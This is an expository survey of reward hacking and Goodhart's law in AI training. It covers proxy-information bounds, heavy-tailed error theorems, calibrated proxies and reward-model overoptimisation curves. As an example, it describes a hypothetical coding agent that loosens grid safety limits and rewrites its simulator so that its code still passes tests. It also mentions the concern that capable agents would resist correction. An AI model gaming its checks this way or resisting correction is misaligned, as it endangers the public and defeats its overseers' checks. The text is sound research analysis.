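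Even with a perfect proxy, an AI system that plans ahead can rank policies in the wrong order, because it also needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to errors in that model. If the set of policies is large enough, an imperfect model nearly always puts at least two of them in the wrong order. Here even a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee. But the paper also shows that if small errors are tolerated, the system is safe up to some planning horizon. This fits the view that failure depends on how far optimisation goes.

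### The information that a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that failure would be catastrophic as well as likely. They consider objectives that score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The question is how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be safe. The argument uses four terms:

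- Contemporary value is the best expected true value of a policy that someone chooses with no information about the environment or people's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would simply fall over and lie there, so the world would stay about as good as it was.
- Primordial value is the best expected true value when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function that someone chooses with no such information. The agent would reshape the world for an arbitrary purpose. On a scale from −1 to 1, Marklund and colleagues have in mind a value close to zero.
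- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face.
- The safety threshold lies between primordial and contemporary value. Performance below it counts as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a limit. A very capable agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Its proxy score is excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is high. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because it would struggle to get even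 one change accepted. Designers can correct any failure they think of, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits:

information in the proxy ≥ D / (highest attainability of any outcome)

where

D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here t is the safety threshold, and the baseline q is primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value that such arbitrary optimisation produces. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities t and q of heads, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

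Dividing by attainability accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. The proxy is in effect a list of outcomes in order of preference, and the agent goes down the list until it finds one it can produce. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the agent will typically pass about a million entries first, so the designer must get about the first million entries mostly right.

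Suppose the highest attainability is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.01. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits

and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits. This is just under 0.3 megabytes, or about as much plain text as a short novel. Other inputs give larger figures:

| Highest attainability | Baseline term | D (bits) | Minimum information |
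|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 megabytes |
| one in a million | 0.000001 | 8.97 | 1.1 megabytes |
| one in a billion | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 gigabytes |
| one in a billion | 0.000001 | 8.97 | 1.1 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues reach a very different estimate for the coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, so the total would be millions or billions of terabytes, which no designer could supply.

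Both calculations put attainability at one in a million or one in a billion, so the gap between them comes from the other factor, D, which is 2.33 bits in one and terabytes in the other. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. It does not depend on the length of a complete description of an outcome, which may well run to terabytes because it includes every prompt, data file and log entry. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes fewer than seven bits. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

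A defender could say that the baseline term really is that small, because hardly any of the possible arrangements of the matter on Earth contain living people. But then the terabyte figure comes from the theorem's assumption about how rare good outcomes are, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile.

The theorem gives only a minimum, so the smaller figure does not show that proxies are safe either. A proxy could contain far more than 0.3 megabytes of information about people's preferences and still lead to catastrophe. Even the minimum may be hard to reach with some methods. A person's choice between two responses gives at most one bit, so a designer who learned only from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, or 2.3 billion if attainability is one in a billion.

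### Whether outcomes and agents behave as the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people hate one blackout would teach the agent nothing about another blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation and prove a second version that divides outcomes into groups. True value is the same throughout a group but independent between groups, and the attainability of a group is the highest probability of producing any outcome in it.

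Grouping outcomes can greatly reduce the minimum. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is possible in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then produce at least one outcome from a given group in about one environment in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With a million outcomes in each group, it falls to less than 4 bits.

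Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much. In their calculation for the coding agent, they assume that all the outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments, so a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome. This seems reasonable for outcomes that differ by one log entry, but less so for a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", which a competent operator can achieve in most environments by one means or another. The minimum therefore depends on how broad a group can be before true value varies within it. If small details often matter a lot, the groups are narrow and the minimum stays large.

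The theorem also assumes an agent that takes its proxy literally. It seems natural to object that an intelligent agent would treat the proxy as imperfect evidence of what people want. Marklund and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their proof also covers an agent that calibrates its scores by replacing each one with the expected true value given the proxy. This agent does at least as well as the literal one, but it needs just as much information to be safe.

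But this agent still learns what people want only from the proxy, and uses its knowledge of the environment only to predict what its actions will cause. An agent that also used that knowledge to infer what people want would escape the conclusion. Contemporary value is defined so that someone who knows nothing can choose a policy whose expected true value is as close to it as they like. An agent that aimed at true value and shared the designer's expectations about the world could always fall back on such a policy, so its expected true value could not be lower than contemporary value, which is at or above the safety threshold. In the grid example, such an agent would see that the engineers had a reason for setting the sensor limits where they did, and that the grid had run acceptably with them. It would need strong evidence before loosening them all.

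Later work by the same researchers supports this objection. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They argue that the ordinary course of events usually contains information about what people want, because people have already changed the world to suit themselves, continue to do so, and evolved to want some of what was already there, such as oxygen. The oxygen example also seems to conflict with another assumption of the earlier theorem, that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

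Some proposals aim to build agents that reason this way. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Inverse Reward Design infers the intended goal from the proxy and the setting in which the designer wrote it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists learning preferences from the environment as a possible remedy. But the remedy works only if the agent aims at true value, and Turner's comparison of two children left open whether training can reliably produce such an agent.

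It is also uncertain whether current systems fit the theorem's description of an agent. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model does not explicitly maximise an objective when people use it. They note that some researchers fear it may behave as if it did, and leave the question of when this would be dangerous to future work.

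### The Goldilocks theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a result in favour of limited optimisation. The agent now assigns a probability to each policy instead of choosing a single one, and its objective includes the usual penalty for KL divergence from a base distribution. The base distribution is uniform over the best policies that someone could choose with no information. The optimisation pressure is the weight on the expected proxy score. At zero pressure, the agent follows the base distribution and achieves contemporary value. As the pressure grows without limit, the agent concentrates on whichever of those policies has the highest proxy score.

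Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and still lets the agent do better than contemporary value at some positive level of optimisation pressure. They assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies in the base distribution sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them. They call the result Goldilocks' Law, because the right amount of pressure is neither too little nor too much.

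The proof uses the rate at which true value changes as pressure first rises above zero, which equals the covariance between the proxy score and true value across the base distribution. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus a large amount of random noise. The noise is independent of the true reward, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance. The true part, however small, makes the covariance positive on average, so a little pressure helps. The same calculation explains the early gains from Gans's original proxy, whose covariance with true value under the base policy is about 0.0097.

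Marklund and colleagues expect a fixed proxy to lead to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent maximises it. But they also prove that even a very uninformative proxy can be useful under mild optimisation. On that point they agree with people who think proxies fail only under strong optimisation.

The concession is limited in two ways. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one a developer has may not be suitable, and the proof relies on errors that are unrelated to the true reward. The theorem also sets no minimum improvement, so a gain too small to notice would satisfy it, and a developer who wanted most of the benefit a capable system could offer might have to optimise much harder than the theorem shows to be safe. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent also limits the value it can produce, and they describe reducing the risk without losing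 that value as an open problem.

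## How the distribution of the proxy's errors decides the outcome

The proof of the Goldilocks theorem used a proxy whose errors had nothing to do with true value. Errors of that kind allow an early gain from optimisation but do not settle what happens later. That depends on how common very large errors are and, in more realistic cases, on whether bad outputs attract them more often than good ones. To study this, researchers write

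proxy score = true value + error

and treat all three as random quantities that vary across the base policy's outputs. It is convenient to measure true value and error from their averages under the base policy, so that both averages are zero.

### Normally distributed error

When true value and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution, average true value rises half as fast as the proxy score, as in the simplest model of regressional failure. Among outputs with a proxy score of u, true value and error have the same average because they are interchangeable. Those averages add up to u, so each is u/2, whether the score is low or extremely high.

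If the variances differ, the half becomes another fraction:

average true value at score u = u × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

To see why, call the fraction k, and call true value minus k times the score the remainder. The remainder has zero covariance with the score, and because the two are jointly normal, they are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, so the average true value at any score is k times that score.

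In this case, the true value rises by less than the proxy score at every level of optimisation pressure, but it never starts to fall. This holds for any method that selects outputs by their proxy score alone, including best-of-n. For reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If both variances are 1 and the KL divergence is K nats, this policy has an average score of 2√K and an average true value of √K. At 9 nats, the average score is 6 and the average true value is 3. A perfect proxy would give an average true value of about 4.2 at the same KL divergence.

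### Light and heavy tails

Normal distributions are a special case because extreme values are so rare. An error has a heavy tail if, for every positive s, the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) as x grows. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that fewer than 1% of normal outcomes more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Under a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, about half of the outcomes above 4 are also above 5, and about half of those above 40 are also above 50.

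The tails of the distributions affect how a high score comes about. If two independent standard normal quantities add up to 8, a split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as a split of 8 and 0. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, the split of 8 and 0 is about three times as likely as 4 and 4. If the total is 20, a split of 20 and 0 is about 77 times as likely as 10 and 10. When true value and error share such a distribution, the average true value is still half the score, by the same symmetry as before, but an individual output with a very high score is almost entirely true value or almost entirely error, with equal probability. If the error has the heavier tail, error becomes the more likely source as the score rises.

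A small example shows how much the tail matters. Half of a base policy's outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. Two proxies both add independent error with mean 0 and variance 1, so both have a correlation of 0.71 with true value. One proxy's error is normal. The other's follows a power law, exceeding any positive x with probability 1/(2(1 + x)³), and is symmetric around zero. The system picks at random among outputs that score at least t, and their average true value is

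[P(error > t − 1) − P(error > t + 1)] / [P(error > t − 1) + P(error > t + 1)]

| Threshold t | True value, normal error | True value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| no selection | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With power-law error, the turning point comes at a threshold of about 0.8, which keeps the top 37% of outputs. At a threshold of 10, a good output needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 11. Under the power law, an error above 9 is only 1.7 times as likely as one above 11, so the threshold barely separates good outputs from bad ones. Under the normal distribution, an error above 9 is about 600 million times as likely.

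The heavy-tailed proxy works better under mild optimisation than the proxy with normally distributed errors. Most of its errors are smaller, because a few huge ones account for much of its variance. A developer who compared the two proxies by discarding the lower-scoring half of the outputs would choose the heavy-tailed one, which fails under stronger optimisation.

Thomas and Kwa state general conditions for this pattern, with a proof in a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). True value and error must be independent, the error's tail must be heavy in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above, and true value's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, the average true value of the outputs that pass the threshold returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic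 Goodhart", which overstates the result, because the average loses only what it had gained.

In this model, selecting on the proxy cannot lower the average true value if the error is independent of the true value. For any fixed error x, an output passes only if its true value is at least t − x, and discarding outputs below a cut-off cannot lower the average of the rest. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average.

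The follow-up also proves a favourable result for error with a light enough tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible beside the chance of exceeding t as t grows. Normal error meets this condition. If true value has no upper limit, its average among the outputs that pass then grows without limit as the threshold rises, whatever the shape of its own tail. The theorem describes only the limit, so the average could still dip along the way. Normal error rules out such a dip because moving from a score of u to a higher score u′ multiplies the relative probability of each true value v by a factor proportional to e^((u′ − u)v/σ²), where σ² is the error's variance. This factor is larger for better outputs, so average true value rises with the score throughout.

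### Heavy tails and the KL divergence penalty

A threshold on the score is a simple model of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, developers hope that the KL divergence penalty will keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope fails if the proxy score has a heavy tail. For any target average score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

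The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a constant c and a large score t, and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. Leave everything else in its old proportions. These outputs score more than t and appear with probability c/t, so they add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

where P is the probability under the base policy. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the product shrinks to zero as t rises. The next table uses c = 10 and compares a power law, where P(score > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

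| t | New probability of scoring above t | KL divergence, power law (nats) | KL divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's errors follow the power law, the policy can raise its average score by ten points with almost no KL divergence by giving a vastly overrated output once in 100,000 responses. The same gain requires about ten nats under the exponential tail, whichever overrated outputs the policy produces more often.

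The construction works for language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can produce any reweighting of complete responses. The construction also needs no assumption about independence. A second theorem shows that if true value has a light tail, its average cannot rise much when the KL divergence is small. Average true value therefore approaches a level no higher than the base policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero and the score goes to infinity.

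Under these conditions, the penalised objective has no maximum for any penalty weight β, because the score can grow without limit while the penalty vanishes. This result does not determine which high-scoring policy training would find. Kwa and colleagues think score and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true value could grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how high the exploits score. Once the average score is very large, nearly all of it comes from the exploits. Reducing the quality of ordinary responses then lowers the score only slightly and leaves more of the permitted KL divergence for exploits, so they expect true value to end up near the base level. This is an informal argument, not one of their theorems.

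By contrast, they prove that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

A developer can also remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but this may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose actual profits have a heavy tail. If its developers limit its reward to a fixed range, the agent loses any incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

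### Tail measurements in 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could have come from a heavy tail.

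Sampling reveals little about outputs rarer than one in several thousand, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate, using a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The highest-scoring sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best of every 600,000 Llama outputs would produce about the same KL divergence and raise the average score far more.

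These results suggest that neither model had the easy exploits that the theorem describes. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the score, not the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly indicates light-tailed error, since heavy tails in true value and error would otherwise have to cancel. The measurements cover two small models from the early 2020s, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, still called for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

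Proxies that measure a system's effects on the world may behave differently from reward models that score text. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce heavy-tailed errors. They simulate a recommender that offers an item, represented by a number, and asks whether the user would have preferred a higher or lower one. The user's taste drifts towards the items the recommender has already shown. The test used to choose among recommenders includes this drift but underestimates it.

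Across 100,000 randomly drawn recommenders, the test score correlated with the true score at 0.8. The recommender with the highest test score had a true score of 986, while the best available had 56,539. The error looked heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence, but it shows how a single mistaken assumption about users can lead a well-correlated proxy to select one of the worst options.

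### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a metric is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They test for each by measuring the correlation between proxy and goal among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. As this group is narrowed to higher scores, a correlation near zero indicates the weak form and a negative correlation indicates the strong form.

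Their clearest example of the weak form has true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error, which is never negative. An exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds some level, the excess has the same distribution whatever the level. Once the threshold is above 1, every output needs some error to pass, and raising the threshold further reduces every output's chance of passing by the same proportion. The average true value of the outputs that pass therefore stays the same. It is about 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1 and about 0.66 when the mean error is 0.5.

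With power-law error and the same bounded goal, true value rises and then falls back to the base level. From this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

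The warning depends on the goal's distribution as well as the error's. In a second example, the errors are equally small relative to the spread of true value, but the goal also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error's. With the bounded goal, problems appeared at around the top 1% of outputs, whereas here the strong form appears only at around the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and the proxy becomes more reliable as optimisation gets stronger.

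The correlation test can mislead. In the normal case, the correlation within the top-scoring group slowly falls to zero, which counts as a weak Goodhart effect, yet true value keeps rising without limit. The correlation falls because the top scores lie close together, so most of the remaining variation in true value is unrelated to them. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore add a benign form, in which the correlation disappears but the goal still reaches its maximum, and redefine the other two forms by what happens to the goal itself.

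| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Nearest degree of proxy divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | no separate term | correlation goes to zero, goal goes to its maximum | shortfall |
| Weak | correlation near zero among top scorers | goal stays below some level short of its maximum | plateau |
| Strong | negative correlation among top scorers | goal goes to its minimum | reversal in the first definition, net harm in the second |

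The same case can thus count as a different form under each definition. The case of good and bad outputs with power-law error is the strong form under the first definition, because true value falls after the turning point, but the weak form under the second, because true value returns to the average rather than the minimum.

### The argument for a general limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They begin with two sources of error that create a gap between what developers want and what they optimise. The training objective is only a proxy, and training does not fully achieve even that objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and algorithms stop before they find the best solution.

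According to the tail theorems, the effect of that gap depends on whether its tail is heavier than the goal's. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know this in advance, because nobody can express the goal mathematically. They consider a light tail unlikely, since a system's behaviour can go wrong along many dimensions that the proxy doesn't constrain. They conclude that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default, and that developers should either stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict the capacity of their models. They add that a capable agent under such optimisation pressure would tend to resist correction, which could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

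Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. The inference from "we cannot know the tail" to "the tail is probably heavy" is even weaker. Having many dimensions of possible error does not by itself make the tail heavy, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. A few dimensions with very large errors would make it heavy, but the theorems do not show whether real systems have them.

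People can also judge samples of a system's outputs without being able to define what makes an output good, and their judgments give some information about where true value starts to fall. This information is poorest for rare, high-scoring outputs and for harms that judges do not notice, so the argument is strongest for systems whose worst failures would be both rare and irreversible. But the argument also makes the limit hard to choose, because if the turning point cannot be located in advance, nobody can be sure that a given limit lies below it.

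### Errors that depend on true value

Most of the favourable results above assume that error is independent of true value, as do the proofs that heavy-tailed error merely returns true value to its base level. Thomas and Kwa expect this assumption to fail. For example, more ambitious plans probably have larger effects, for better or worse, and are also harder to judge. A reviewer of their article objects more strongly that a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations people chose it for and fails elsewhere. An expert may judge most research proposals well but misjudge one designed to manipulate the expert, and such errors do not resemble random noise.

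In the normal case, dependence makes surprisingly little difference. Majka and El-Mhamdi let true value have variance a, error have variance b and the two have covariance c. Average true value then rises with the score threshold at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The rate is one half when the variances are equal and the covariance is zero, as before. The paper assumes that true value varies more than error, which guarantees a positive rate. Without that assumption the rate can be negative. If true value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers true value by a quarter of a unit. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with true value even before optimisation, so an ordinary test would expose the problem. When true value and error are jointly normal, the same rate applies at every level of pressure, so there is no turning point.

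Light tails no longer give this protection once the relationship takes another form. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. True value follows a standard normal distribution. When it lies between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal error with variance 4, and otherwise the proxy is exact. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Even so, true value does not grow without limit as the threshold rises:

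| Threshold | Average true value of outputs that pass |
|---|---|
| no selection | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.57 |

At a threshold of 3.6, more than 99% of the outputs that pass are mediocre outputs with large positive errors, since errors that large are far more common than true values above 3.6. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value goes to zero in the limit, which would erase all the gain, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1. At very high thresholds, nearly every output that passes comes from the middle band, where outputs with true values close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass. The example therefore shows a reversal followed by a slow and limited recovery. It still refutes the idea that light-tailed, unbiased error is enough for true value to keep growing.

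Dependence can also cause net harm. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. A judge scores good answers correctly but errs by 3 points on bad ones, upwards or downwards with equal probability, so bad answers score either 2 or −4. The errors are bounded and average zero for both kinds of answer, but every answer with the top score is bad.

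Heavy-tailed errors can cause unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail where true value is lower. Very high scores then come mostly from terrible outputs, and average true value falls towards minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. But a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on true value. In a related example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value is never negative and large errors occur mainly where it is close to zero. Selection drives true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error then requires an even smaller true value.

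Kwa and colleagues think the reversals that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models occurred because error and true value were not independent. Their own tests found light-tailed error, which should not cause a reversal when it is independent of true value. They suggest that policies that select for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested. They did not measure error and true value on the same outputs, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Their work does draw attention to which outputs a reward model misjudges, rather than how large its errors are.

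### Calibrated proxies

In the example of the judge, the errors average zero across answers of a given quality, but not across answers with a given score. Every answer that scores 2 has a true value of −1, so its score is 3 points too high. A calibrated proxy would replace each score with the average true value of the answers that receive it. Answers that had scored 2 or −4 would then get −1, the good ones would stay at 1, and selecting the highest score would always produce a good answer.

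This holds generally if the score equals expected true value given everything that the selection depends on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the argument as a step in a proof. In their model, each possible response i has an unknown true reward Rᵢ. T is the set of recorded preferences and A is the set of responses that suit the current prompt. A policy π sees T and A and picks a response. The proxy score of response i is E[Rᵢ | T], its expected true reward given the preference data. Then

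expected true reward of the chosen response
= E[ Σ π(i | T, A) × E[Rᵢ | T, A] ]
= E[ Σ π(i | T, A) × E[Rᵢ | T] ]
= expected proxy score of the chosen response

The first step works because the policy's only information about the rewards is T and A, so once T and A are known, its choice adds no information about the rewards. The second step relies on the assumption that A is independent of the rewards and the preference data.

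Any change of policy that raises the expected score therefore raises expected true value by the same amount. This rules out both shortfall and reversal, however strong the optimisation and whatever the shape of the tail. It also removes the optimiser's curse, because an option's expected value already accounts for the chance that the evidence about it is misleading. The guarantee holds only on average, so an individual choice can still turn out badly. A calibrated score may also contain too little information to be of much use.

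In the normal case with equal variances, calibration halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but with heavy-tailed error it changes the ranking. In the earlier example with good and bad outputs and power-law error, outputs that score exactly 1 have an average true value of about 0.98, while those that score exactly 10 average about 0.35. A calibrated proxy would rank the first group higher, because a very high score is a sign of error.

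Trained reward models do not meet the condition. One reason is that standard training picks the single most likely set of scores instead of averaging over all the sets that the data allow. Suppose that one response has won its only comparison with a standard opponent and another has won 90 out of 100. The most likely win rates are 100% and 90%. If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rates are 67% and 89%, which reverses the order. A neural network shares information between similar responses, so it seldom makes such a crude mistake, but its scores also tend to rely too much on thin evidence. Zhu and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, showed that a policy trained on plain maximum-likelihood estimates can fail where one trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates succeeds.

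Preference data also record what judges chose, which may differ from what is good. If judges tend to prefer confident answers, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still overrate confident mistakes. Optimising against a reward model perfectly calibrated to the judges would then guarantee only that their approval keeps rising.

The phrase "everything that the selection depends on" also makes the condition hard to meet. The calibrated agent that Marklund and colleagues considered chooses using its knowledge of the environment, so it meets the condition only if that knowledge carries no further information about what people want. The condition is easier to meet for best-of-n, which selects only on scores. For a given prompt, it is enough that the base policy's responses with each score have that score as their average true value. A developer could try to check this and correct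 the scores by sampling responses and measuring their true value. But ordinary responses provide evidence mainly about ordinary scores. To correct the scores that best-of-60,000 typically selects, the developer must measure the true value of responses that turn up about once in 60,000 draws.

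## What reward-model overoptimisation curves show

Human judgements of such rare responses are expensive, so most researchers who study over-optimisation use a second, larger reward model in place of the true goal. This model can score as many responses as they like, so they can plot its scores against optimisation pressure and see where the scores start to fall.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early curve based on human judgements. Researchers trained language models to summarise text by reinforcement learning against a reward model, varied the strength of the KL divergence penalty, and measured how much people liked the results. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences. One of the policies had a KL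 divergence of 250 from the base policy, far more than best-of-n can reach.

### The experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the effect more carefully. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is called the gold reward, to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons between pairs of responses. It always marked the response with the higher gold reward as better. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is normally much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

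One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" scored highest on the proxy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, the highest scorer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward for one question fluctuates like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

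Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the average gain in gold reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the gold reward. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for each method and proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL divergence penalty.)

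The square root has a simple explanation. Suppose that an optimiser multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(t × proxy score). For small t, average true value rises by about t × C, where C is the covariance between the proxy score and true value. The KL divergence is about t²V/2, where V is the variance of the proxy score. Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ √2 × (C/√V) × √(KL divergence)

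so the gain is at first proportional to d. The normal case with variances of 1 corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. A positive β makes the curve bend downwards.

The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried versions with a finite slope at zero, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

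Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula on data collected after they chose it, a stricter test that few results in this field have faced. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the gold rewards when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Although n rose sixtyfold, d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was fairly short. They found no equally good formula for the proxy score.

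### Where the turning points lie

For best-of-n, the slope of R with respect to d is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at the turning point,

d = α/(2β)

where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gain, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero, and net harm begins, at d = α/β. That is twice the d of the turning point, and therefore four times its KL divergence.

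The next table uses three values of β, with α set to 1. These numbers are illustrative, not the ones that Gao and colleagues fitted.

| β | KL divergence at turning point (nats) | Draws at turning point | Gain at turning point | KL divergence where net harm begins (nats) | Draws where net harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 43 | 0.83 | 11.1 | 180,000 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 25 | 2 × 10^11 |
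| 0.1 | 25 | 2 × 10^11 | 2.5 | 100 | 7 × 10^43 |

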